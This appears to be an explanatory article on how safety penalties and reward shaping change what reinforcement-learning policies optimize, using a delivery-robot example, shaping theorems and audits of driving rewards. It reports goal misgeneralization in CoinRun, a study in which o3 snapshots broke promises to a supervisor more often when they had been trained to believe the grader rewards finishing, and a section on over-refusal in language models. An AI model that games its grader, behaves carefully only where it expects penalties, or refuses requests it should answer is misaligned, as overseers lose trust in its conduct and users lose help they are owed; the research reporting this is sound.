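# When safety penalties change what a trained policy optimizes

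## What is a safety penalty, and what does a trained policy optimize?

A safety penalty is a negative reward that designers add during training to teach a system to avoid some harm. Designers use it in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers have used safety penalties to train simulated robots and cars, and companies use a version of the same idea in training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests.

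The usual example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its path. If the designers reward only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because the reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks. The simple fix is to add a negative reward for knocking it over. Amodei and colleagues doubted that this would scale, because nobody can list every possible disruption in a room and assign each one a penalty. Even for the vase alone, the penalty creates a tradeoff, because the path through the vase was faster. A penalty that makes the robot take another path also makes it slower, and the size of the penalty determines how much time the robot will give up to avoid the vase.

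### States, actions and returns

At each step of a task, the system observes a state and takes an action. Its policy is the rule, learned in training, for choosing an action in each state. A policy may choose partly at random, so in general it assigns a probability to every action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as a minimal example. The state is the temperature of the room, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The physics of the room, which the thermostat cannot alter, determines how the temperature responds to the heater. Training starts with roughly random switching, and over many attempts the policy settles into a sensible rule, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off above it.

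An action can pay now and cost later, so training does not aim at the reward of a single step. It aims at the return, which is the total reward over an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor gamma (γ), a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. And because chance plays a part in most tasks, the score of a policy π is its expected return, the average over everything that might happen:

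J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The best policy is the one with the highest score, and there can be ties. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that this score ranks every possible policy. A change to the reward can therefore change the ranking, and with it the result of training.

Now call the reward for doing the job the task reward, r, and let c stand for a measure of harm. The penalized reward is

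r − λc

where lambda (λ), the penalty weight, is the number of units of task reward that one unit of harm costs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote their penalty in this form (with a different letter for the weight) and explained its appeal with two jobs. In one, an agent must get from A to B quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other it must make an omelette. Both jobs, done the obvious way, break something for good. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the few moments saved by walking through the vase but does not outweigh the large reward for the omelette. A constraint, which is a fixed limit on harm, would be less flexible: a rule against all irreversible changes would forbid the omelette no matter how much anyone wanted it.

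Designers can sometimes make c measure the harm itself, such as a collision, but often it measures only a sign of harm. Krakovna and colleagues measured how far the agent had moved the world from a baseline state. Amodei and colleagues had warned that such measures depend on how one describes the world. For example, a room with a spinning fan might count as unchanging or as constantly changing. Knox and colleagues reviewed published reward functions for self-driving cars and found one that penalized lane changes. That penalty would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room, even though doing so would make a collision less likely.

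Researchers call adding rewards to the task reward "reward shaping", and they first used it to speed up learning. One kind, potential-based shaping, doesn't change which policies are best. A safety penalty is meant to change which policies are best, at least when the best policy for the task alone is unsafe.

### A delivery robot

The vase needs some numbers before anyone can say what a penalty does to it. Suppose a robot has one parcel to deliver and chooses once among these options:

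| Choice | Task value | Chance of breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 5% |
| Long route | 7 | 1% |
| Stay put | 0 | 0% |

The task value is the value of the delivery minus a deduction for the time it takes, and a broken vase does not reduce it. Harm, c, is 1 if the vase breaks and 0 if it does not, so the expected harm of each choice is the probability that the vase breaks. The expected penalized return is the task value minus λ times that probability. Discounting has no effect because there is only one decision. With no penalty, the short route is best.

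These figures are invented, and the example is simpler than any real task because the odds are known exactly and only one thing can break. It still distinguishes two forms of caution, and a penalty can move a policy toward either one. Taking the long route does the same job more carefully but takes longer. Staying put is the only choice with no risk, but it is also the only one that leaves the parcel undelivered.

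### What "optimizes" can mean

When people say a trained robot "optimizes" its reward, they can mean different things, and much of the confusion about safety penalties comes from switching between these meanings.

"What a trained policy optimizes" can refer to the reward as written, which is a formula that anyone can examine before training to see how it ranks outcomes. For example, they can check how a broken vase compares with the three-unit difference in value between the short and long routes. Adding a penalty with any weight above zero changes the formula.

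It can also refer to the policy that would maximize that formula. A penalty may not change this policy, because the short route still scores highest if the penalty's weight is very small. The robot's problem is small enough that one can find the best policy by hand. Nobody can do that for a car in traffic or a language model, but it still makes sense to ask in which direction a penalty would shift the best policy.

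It can also refer to the behaviour that training reaches. Training has limited time and experience, so it can stop short of the best policy. Knox and colleagues discuss the concern that a heavy collision penalty will leave a learning car stuck at a standstill. The same could happen to the robot. Early in training, it might hit the vase half the time on either route. Standing still may be its best option at that level of skill, but a robot that stands still gets no practice. The best policy under the penalized reward might be to take the long route carefully, and training would never reach it.

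A policy can also earn full reward in training while learning something other than what its designers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward was 10 for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the result. When the coin is always at the end, "run right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward, so the reward could not distinguish between them. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer.

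A penalty leaves the same kind of gap. If the vase always stood in the short corridor during training, the robot could learn to avoid that corridor rather than vases. It would pass every test in that building, but in a new building it might take a detour around an empty corridor and hit a vase on the way. The CoinRun agents were learning from a positive reward in a video game, so the experiment shows that this kind of gap can occur but doesn't measure how often penalties cause it.

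None of these senses requires the robot to have the reward as its goal, or to represent it at all. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward in training makes certain actions more likely in similar situations. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can, the robot acquires a habit of dealing with trash, but not necessarily an interest in the button. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, add that quite different motives can produce the same high-scoring conduct. A system might seek reward, seek something that would let it gain influence later, or run on a patchwork of narrow habits. They also observe that current language models "hardly behave optimally" when judged by reward, and stay closer to what they learned from text before reinforcement learning began. So the fact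 that a robot walks around the vase is not, by itself, evidence that it represents the penalty for breaking it.

Some trained systems may pursue reward. Turner's essay allowed for exceptions and left open what happens when training starts from a language model, and there is now evidence on that case. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained copies of each snapshot further on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Some copies were trained on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task over honesty, and others on documents saying the opposite. The researchers then gave the copies coding work in which the model had to choose between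 finishing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after training on documents saying that it rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Reinforcement learning can produce a system whose behavior depends heavily on what it has learned about its grader, and in this run the dependence grew as training went on. Such a system could be careful where it expects a penalty and careless where it does not. The snapshots were not finished products, and Højmark and colleagues treat the tendency as a matter of degree that varies with the kind of task. Finding out whether a given system has it requires testing, because it can't be inferred from the reward formula.

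### Fine-tuning from human feedback

The same terms apply to language models with a few changes. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, the state is a prompt, the action is the whole response, and one prompt with one response makes up an episode, so there is normally nothing to discount. Because no simple formula can score a helpful answer, developers collect comparisons, in which people pick the better of two responses, and use them to train a reward model that scores new responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to increase this score minus a KL penalty. The penalty is a strength β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The KL penalty is meant to stop the model from over-fitting to an imperfect reward model. It is not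 a safety penalty, because it applies to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. The reward model's scores can themselves discourage harmful responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had one group of workers pick the more helpful of two responses and another group provoke the model and pick the more harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets of choices gives harmful responses lower scores, although the formula has no separate λ. Training on human preferences is now one of several stages, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

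### Overcaution and over-refusal

Overcaution means giving up task value to avoid a risk that the designers would have accepted. In a language model, it appears as over-refusal, which means declining a request that the model should have answered. Bai and colleagues noted that too much emphasis on avoiding harm can produce "safe" responses that are of no use to the person asking, while too much emphasis on being helpful can lead a model to assist with harm.

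Behaviour alone cannot show that a policy is overcautious. A delivery robot that always uses the long route wastes three units of value on every parcel if its owners would accept a 5% risk to the vase for a quicker delivery. If they would accept a 1% risk but not 5%, the robot is doing what they want. If the vase is a museum piece that they would not risk for any parcel, even the long route is too risky and the robot should stay where it is.

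Knox and colleagues propose calculating a reward function's indifference point, the level of risk at which acting and not acting score equally well, and comparing it with the risk that people accept. For driving, they took very rough bounds from American law, which allows 16-year-olds to drive but forbids drunk driving. This suggests that people accept a risk somewhere between the crash rates of those two groups. The method requires deciding whose risk tolerance counts. They list passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in how a car drives, and expect the weight of their interests to vary by region.

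A standard of this kind also helps find the cause of overcaution. If a robot never leaves its dock, the penalty weight in its reward may be too large, in which case better training will only make it stay there more reliably. Or the reward may be fine, and training may have stalled while the robot was still clumsy. An observer can't tell which is the cause just by seeing the idle robot, and lowering the weight is the right lasting fix only if the weight is too large.

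For language models the standard is harder to define. Bai and colleagues mostly let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so no written rule determined when a refusal was wrong. The two sets of judgements also conflicted so sharply that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting the other. The same refusal could therefore be the better response under one set of judgements and the worse response under the other. A count of refusals measures over-refusal only if someone has specified which of those requests the model should have answered.

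## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

A heavy penalty or stalled training can each leave a robot idle, but only the penalty changes which policy is best. You can often check on paper whether an added reward changes the best policy, using a method researchers worked out in the 1990s. They wanted to speed up learning, rather than improve safety, by adding rewards that left the best policy unchanged.

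Researchers needed a rule for adding rewards because rewards meant as hints had led agents to learn the wrong behavior. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to steer a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains the failure with simple arithmetic. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step toward the goal gives an extra 3. A step forward and a step back then total 2 − 1 = 1, so a rider that repeats them forever collects more reward than it would get from reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because the two steps then total −2, the same as without the hints.

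### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. Give every state s a score Φ(s), known as its potential. Then add to the task reward, for each move from a state s to a next state s′, the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that it leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever scores the designers choose.

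The proof needs only addition. Take one run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The return discounts each step by another factor of γ, so the added rewards contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so does every other term in the middle. Only the two ends survive:

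γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero. If the task does end, designers can make that term zero by giving the final state a potential of zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), and a policy has no influence over where it starts. So for every policy π,

J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

where J′ is the expected return with the added rewards. Every policy's score moves by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. Because the shift applies to all policies, as Klassen points out, a nearly best policy also remains nearly best. The same sum works from any later state: the value of each action available in s falls by Φ(s), which is the same for all of them.

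The added rewards cancel only if a policy loses on leaving a state whatever added reward it gained by entering. A penalty for every lane change, like the one Knox and colleagues found in a published driving reward, does not meet this condition, because changing back adds a second penalty instead of cancelling the first.

### A charge for danger that comes back

Suppose the delivery robot now needs two moves to reach the customer. From the dock, it first enters either the corridor, the short route with the vase in it, or the hall, the long route. The designers want the robot to be wary of the corridor, so they give it a potential of −20 and leave every other state at zero. With γ at 0.9, entering the corridor brings an added reward of 0.9 × (−20) − 0 = −18. Leaving it brings 0 − (−20) = +20, which is discounted to 18 because it comes one step later. The two added rewards cancel, so the short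 route is still worth 3 more than the long one, and a robot that would have accepted a 5% risk to the vase without them will still accept it.

The designers could tie the potential to the harm itself by giving every state with a broken vase a potential of −100. If we leave out discounting for simplicity, the robot loses 100 when the vase breaks and gets it back when the episode ends in a state of potential zero, so this penalty doesn't change the best policy either.

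Shaping rewards based on potentials can change the best policy if a run ends in a state whose potential isn't zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent starts from a state of potential zero and chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward but a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ to the agent and the second is worth 1000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward on the last move only, but he found that this shifts the problem to the states one step before the end. The reliable fix is to set the potential to zero at whatever state a run stops in, including an ordinary state where a time limit cuts the run short. The same state can keep its usual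 potential in runs that pass through it.

If the designers of the delivery robot deliberately break this rule and leave the potential at −100 when an episode ends with a broken vase, nothing cancels the −100. It lowers the expected total by 5 on the short route and by 1 on the long route, leaving totals of 5 and 6, so the long route becomes the best choice. This is an ordinary safety penalty with a weight of 100. Grześ tells designers to remove the leftover term because it can change the best policy, but here that term deters the robot from breaking the vase.

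Even adding the same amount c to every reward can change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that this is potential-based shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. It therefore leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends. In a task that ends, the final state would need a potential of zero but has c/(γ − 1) instead, so the best policy can change. For example, a small bonus for each step without an accident can make it worthwhile to delay finishing the task.

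### What a refunded charge can still do

A penalty that is later cancelled out can still speed up learning. If the reward already contains a real penalty for broken vases, but the robot breaks one on only 5% of its trips down the corridor, it may take a long time to learn that the corridor is a bad idea. Assigning the corridor a low potential penalizes the robot every time it enters. This doesn't change which policy is best, so it doesn't make the best policy any more cautious.

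Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that potential-based shaping can have the same effect as changing a learning program's starting estimates. Many such programs keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return that will follow each action in each state. Wiewiora compared a program that receives shaping with one that doesn't, but whose estimates for each state s start out higher by Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, they revise their estimates by identical amounts. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the error that the shaped program corrects at each step. The unshaped program's error includes the same two terms because its estimates for s′ and s started out higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s). The two programs will also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between estimates within a state, as nearly all the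 usual methods do.

So a potential of −20 on the corridor has the same effect as a pessimistic initial estimate of the corridor's value. Suppose the robot fully replaces an old estimate each time it learns something, again without discounting. On its first trip it enters the corridor, finds an estimate of −20 there, and lowers its estimate for the short route to −20. It then completes the delivery and learns that the corridor leads to 10. Back at the dock, however, its estimate for the short route is still −20, so it takes the long route. Only another trip down the corridor, made at random, corrects that estimate. If the robot stops exploring before then, it will keep taking the long route, although the short route is best under both the original reward and the shaped one. This avoidance comes from unfinished learning, and more exploration would remove it, though an observer might mistake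 it for deterrence.

The program's starting value estimates can have a large effect on learning. Müller and Kudenko trained a program to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each square as the potential, which is the best potential possible. When the program's estimates started at zero, it found a good route quickly. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. The theorem guarantees that the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged in all of these runs, but not that training will find that policy.

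### Necessity is a claim about the worst case

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, potential-based shaping is the only change guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or shifting it by a constant. Other added rewards may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular environment. Bahrpeyma (2026) makes this point in a review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, because people sometimes take the converse to mean that any other added reward will change the best policy.

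Whether a penalty that is not potential-based changes the best choice depends on the environment as well as the penalty. With a penalty weight of 10, the robot's short route scores 9.5 and the long route 6.9, so the short route is still the best choice. In a building where the long route is hardly any slower and has a task value of 9.8, the same penalty does change the best choice, because the long route scores 9.7 and the short route still scores 9.5.

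For a single known environment, the full set of harmless changes is much wider. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, described it exactly. Let R₂ be the new reward. It keeps the same best policies if and only if there is some score Ψ(s) for each state such that, for every action,

E[R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

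with equality for the actions that were best under the old reward and for no others. Here Ψ(s) is the highest return available from s under the new reward. In plain terms, designers may reprice everything they like as long as the best actions in each state stay level with one another and all the other actions stay strictly worse. In the robot's single choice, any change that keeps the short route on top will do.

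Skalse and colleagues show that designers can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the best policy, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. This matters for safety because the original and modified rewards can produce different best policies if the environment changes. For example, a penalty of 100 for each broken vase reduces the robot's reward by an average of 5 per trip on the short route and 1 on the long route. Fixed penalties of 5 for taking the short route and 1 for taking the long route have the same averages, so they produce the same best policy in this building. If the owners then remove the vase from the corridor, the short route scores 10 under the breakage penalty, and the robot takes it. Under the fixed penalties, the short route still scores 5 and the long route 6, so the robot takes the long route even though there is no vase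 to avoid.

Two rewards can thus be equivalent in training but favor different policies in a new building. Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. If the probabilities of what happens next differ between the old and new environments for every action in every state, then for any policy, there is a reward that matches the original on average in the old environment but makes that policy best in the new one. Designers who replace a measure of harm with a penalty on risky-looking actions therefore can't assume the two will give the same policy elsewhere just because they did in the simulator.

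### Potentials that depend on actions

Most safety advice concerns actions, such as "do not take the corridor", so a designer may want potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. The added reward is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a is the current action and a′ the next one. When these rewards are summed, the middle terms cancel and leave −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates whenever it picks an action, or the best policy can change.

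Suppose that, in the one-choice version of the robot's problem, the short route has a potential of 5, the long route has 1, and staying put has 0. The episode ends after the choice, so the added rewards are −5, −1 and 0, the same as the safety penalty with a weight of 100. The robot learns values of 5, 6 and 0. If it picks the highest learned value, it takes the long route. If it first adds the potentials back, the totals are 10, 7 and 0, and it takes the short route. Whether this "potential-based" reward works as a safety penalty or has no lasting effect therefore depends only on whether the program adds the potentials back when it chooses.

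In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any advice, written as an ordinary reward, into a potential. The agent learns the potential alongside its policy, by training on the negative of the advice, until the differences in potential reproduce the advice. They reasoned that if the potential starts at zero, there is nothing to add back to the learned action values. Behboudian and colleagues, with Harutyunyan among the co-authors, later showed that this is false. The potential changes during learning, and the amount to add back is the current potential, not the initial one. Once the agent has learned the advice, that amount differs between actions, so bad advice can lead the agent to a worse policy.

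The original experiments used only good advice, so nobody had noticed the error. In one, the goal was at the bottom right of a grid and the advice was to move right or down. Behboudian and colleagues worked out the correction that restores the guarantee, but found that with it, good advice no longer made learning faster. They proposed instead to let advice bias the agent's choices early in training and then fade the bias to zero. After that, the best policy is the one for the task alone. This works for hints, but it would not work for a safety penalty that has to keep deterring the agent.

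Potentials may also change over time without containing any advice. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the added terms still cancel if the potential used on arriving in a state is the same one used on leaving it. Bahrpeyma describes how ordinary training code can break this condition. Many programs store past moves and learn from them again later. If the program updates the potential of the state it arrived in but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both values together restores the potential-based form, although the learning target then changes with every update. The review also reports a looser guarantee, proved by Lidayan and colleagues in 2025, for potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. If such a potential is bounded and only rises during training, the agent eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best return.

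### Correcting the added reward instead of restricting it

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied curiosity bonuses in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. These bonuses reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, but they can distract it from its task. An earlier method gave out the bonuses during an episode and subtracted them all on the last step, scaled up to offset discounting. An episode of the video game Montezuma's Revenge can last 4,500 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99, this scaling can multiply a bonus by about 10¹⁹. When Forbes and colleagues tried the method on the game, the agent almost immediately learned to stand still and never scored a point.

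Their own method, ADOPS, estimates the returns from the task and from the bonuses separately. It changes a bonus only when the bonus would make the wrong action for the task look best, or make a right one look worse than another, and then only by enough to correct the ranking. The total bonus can therefore depend on what the agent does, which potential-based methods do not allow. The proof assumes that training settles only on policies that no small change would clearly improve. In the experiments, all three variants of ADOPS scored higher than earlier methods that guarantee the best policy stays the same, and one variant also beat the plain curiosity bonus by a statistically significant margin.

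If designers fed a safety penalty into ADOPS, the method would cancel the penalty's effect on which policy is best. With a weight of 100, the long route scores 6 and the short route scores 5. The short route is best for the task alone, so an ideal version of the method would subtract a little more than 1 from the long route's score, and the robot would go back to the corridor. This kind of guarantee preserves the best policy for the task reward as written, even if that reward leaves out the vase.

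### One prompt, one response

Language models are a simpler case, because an episode is usually just one prompt, x, and one response. The potential at the end has to be zero, so the added reward is

γ × 0 − Φ(x) = −Φ(x)

An added reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it depends only on the prompt. For example, developers could add 5 points to every response to a medical question, or subtract 50 points from every response to a question about explosives, and the best response to each prompt would stay the same.

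Any added score that differs between two responses to the same prompt can change the best policy for some task rewards. Suppose the score gives response A two points more than response B. If the task reward puts B one point ahead of A and all other responses far behind, B is the best response for the task, but A is the best once the score is added. For example, suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A direct answer earns 8 for helpfulness, and a vague suggestion to consult a professional earns 7. A safety score that subtracts 2 points for any mention of toxic gas lowers the direct answer to 6, so the vague one wins. If the direct answer had earned 10, it would still have won. A harmlessness score has to differ between responses, because it cannot favor a refusal over a dangerous answer if it scores both the same.

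Splitting the response into smaller actions does not change this result. Some training methods treat every word or word fragment as a separate action, with the text so far as the state. A potential could then penalize the model as soon as its answer starts to look dangerous. But if the potential is zero on the finished text, the added penalties and rewards over the whole response still sum to −Φ(x), so a finished dangerous answer is penalized no more than any other.

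The theorem also assumes a task reward to preserve. Bahrpeyma distinguishes adding to a task reward from replacing it, and counts training on a learned reward model as replacing it. When a single reward model is trained on judgements of both helpfulness and harm, there is no separate task reward to compare it with. One can still ask whether the harm judgements changed the best response, but only after specifying what the reward would have been without them.

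### When the size of the reward matters

In theory, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, because it scales every policy's return equally and so preserves their ranking. The penalty has to be multiplied along with the task reward, since doubling only the task reward halves the penalty's relative weight.

Uneven rescaling can undo a penalty even when it keeps all outcomes in the same order. With a charge of 100 for breakage, the robot's possible totals are 10 or −90 on the short route and 7 or −93 on the long route. Suppose a programmer divides the negative totals by 10 to avoid extreme numbers. The order stays the same, but the short route now averages about 9.1 and the long route about 6.8, so the robot takes the short route again. Skalse and colleagues explain that when outcomes are uncertain, the best policy depends on how much better one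 outcome is than another, which a ranking doesn't show. Clipping, which cuts off rewards beyond a limit, carries the same risk. Forbes and colleagues chose not to clip the game's rewards to the range from −1 to 1, as earlier work had done, because rewards of 1,000 and 2,000 would then have counted the same.

Under a KL penalty of strength β, multiplying the reward by a constant changes the best policy. Doubling the reward while leaving β alone has the same effect as halving β, so the best policy moves further from the starting model. Two teams that use the same reward model at different scales, with the same β, are therefore training toward different policies, even though their reward models rank every pair of responses identically. Skalse and colleagues prove the matching result for training that adds a bonus for randomness, which is closely related to a KL penalty toward a starting model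 that picks every action equally often. In that setting, multiplying the reward changes the resulting policy, but potential-based shaping still does not. An offset that depends only on the prompt also leaves the best policy unchanged under a KL penalty, since it adds the same amount to every policy's score.

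## What trade between task and harm does a penalty set?

The penalty weight λ is the most task value that the best policy will give up to avoid one unit of expected harm. In the delivery robot's one-choice problem, the short route scores 10 − 0.05λ, the long route scores 7 − 0.01λ, and staying put scores 0.

The long route gives up 3 units of task value to lower the chance of a broken vase by 4 percentage points. That is 3/0.04 = 75 units per vase, so the long route is better than the short one when λ is above 75. Staying put gives up another 7 units to remove the last percentage point of risk, which is 7/0.01 = 700 units per vase.

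| Penalty weight | Short route | Long route | Stay put | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 | Short route |
| 50 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0 | Short route |
| 75 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 0 | Short and long tie |
| 100 | 5 | 6 | 0 | Long route |
| 500 | −15 | 2 | 0 | Long route |
| 700 | −25 | 0 | 0 | Long and staying tie |
| 1,000 | −40 | −3 | 0 | Stay put |

The best policy does not change between the thresholds. The robot behaves the same way at weights of 100, 300 and 600 but stops delivering at 800, so a designer who tries only the first three may decide that the weight hardly matters. The switches are abrupt because the robot has only three options. If it could also choose its speed in the corridor, it might slow down gradually as the weight rose.

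The idea of a price holds for any task, however many policies there are. Suppose policy A is best at a weight λ₁ and policy B is best at a higher weight λ₂. Write V for a policy's task value and H for its expected harm. Then

V_A − λ₁H_A ≥ V_B − λ₁H_B

V_B − λ₂H_B ≥ V_A − λ₂H_A

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(H_A − H_B) ≥ 0, so raising the weight cannot make the best policy more harmful. If B is less harmful, rearranging each line shows that the task value lost per unit of harm avoided lies between λ₁ and λ₂. For example, when the robot's weight goes from 50 to 100, the robot gives up 75 units of task value per unit of harm avoided.

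A price does not cap harm. If building work made the long route slower, so that its task value fell from 7 to 4, avoiding the corridor would cost 6/0.04 = 150 units per vase. A robot with a weight of 100 would go back to the short route, and the risk to the vase would rise from 1% to 5% although nobody had touched the reward. (Some training methods therefore adjust the weight until harm meets a stated limit.)

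The penalty weight matters only relative to the task reward, so scoring deliveries at 100 and 70 instead of 10 and 7 would raise the thresholds to 750 and 7,000. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) complain that designers of self-driving rewards often set the collision penalty by hand, although its effect depends on the size of every other term in the reward. Many of the penalties they reviewed are also the same for every collision, whether the car bumps something at low speed or hits a pedestrian at high speed.

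One way to pick a weight is to try several and see how much task reward remains. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries weights of 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. It sets a ceiling at the largest weight up to which the return stayed above 75% of the return with no penalty. For the delivery robot, this rule would give a ceiling of 30. At that weight the robot still takes the short route, but at 100 it takes the long route and keeps only 70% of its task value. The rule limits how much task reward the robot can lose, but it doesn't take the value of the vase into account.

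The size of the ceiling can greatly affect how much harm a policy causes. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared ceilings of 2, 5 and 10. In a simulated drone task, average harm was about 13 times the permitted level with a ceiling of 2, about a quarter of that level with 5, and zero with 10. In tasks where harm was already low, the higher ceilings could reduce task reward.

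### Indifference points

To find the indifference point of a finished reward function, Knox and colleagues compare three outcomes: a failed attempt A, not trying B, and a successful attempt C. Let G be the return of each. The reward function is indifferent between trying and not trying when the probability of success, p, satisfies

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

At the indifference point, the risk is 1 − p. With a weight of 100 and a delivery worth 10, the robot gets 10 for a success, 10 − 100 = −90 for a delivery with a broken vase, and 0 for staying put. The equation gives p = 0.9, so delivering has a higher expected reward than staying put at any risk below 10%. If the owners would accept only a 2% risk for such a delivery, the weight should be 500.

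The same equation can be rearranged into a ratio:

p/(1 − p) = [G(B) − G(A)] / [G(C) − G(B)]

The left side is the number of successes per failure at which trying yields the same expected reward as not trying. The right side is the reward lost by failing divided by the reward gained by succeeding, both measured against not trying. For the robot, this ratio is 90/10, or nine safe deliveries per broken vase. A designer can therefore make riskier attempts worthwhile without changing the penalty for failure, either by raising the reward for success or by lowering the reward for inaction.

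### The audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied these tests to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, and studied 10 of them closely. They had to write to the researchers behind most of the 10, because only one paper gave its full reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

The auditors judged that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping. Their rewards encouraged a style of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or overtaking, as well as the outcomes of a trip. Eight of the 13 were studied closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy.

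The auditors then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both returns for nine reward functions, and the crash scored higher in seven of them. The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA driving simulator gives 1 point per metre, so a car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip earns 500 points for distance, plus 3 for gaining speed. It loses 2 for ending up in the wrong lane and 0.00002 for being completely wrecked, which leaves 501, against 0 for the parked car. In a reward function from 2020, the parked car lost about 3,700 points, mostly for failing to keep up its target speed, while the car that crashed gained 175.

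A completed trip still scored higher than a crash in both cases (1,003 points in the CARLA example), so either reward encourages a car to avoid crashing when it can, but not to stay parked when a crash is certain.

For the two functions that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point and converted it into a distance. At the break-even rate a car completes p/(1 − p) trips for each crash, and the crash itself comes halfway through another trip, so

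km per collision = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × trip length in km

One of the two was a reward for crossing intersections, with 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. A successful crossing returns 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until time runs out −1. Trying to cross therefore scores the same as waiting when the probability of success is 9.1/10.9, or about 83%, which is about one crash in six attempts. With crossings of about 20 metres, that is one collision every 0.11 km.

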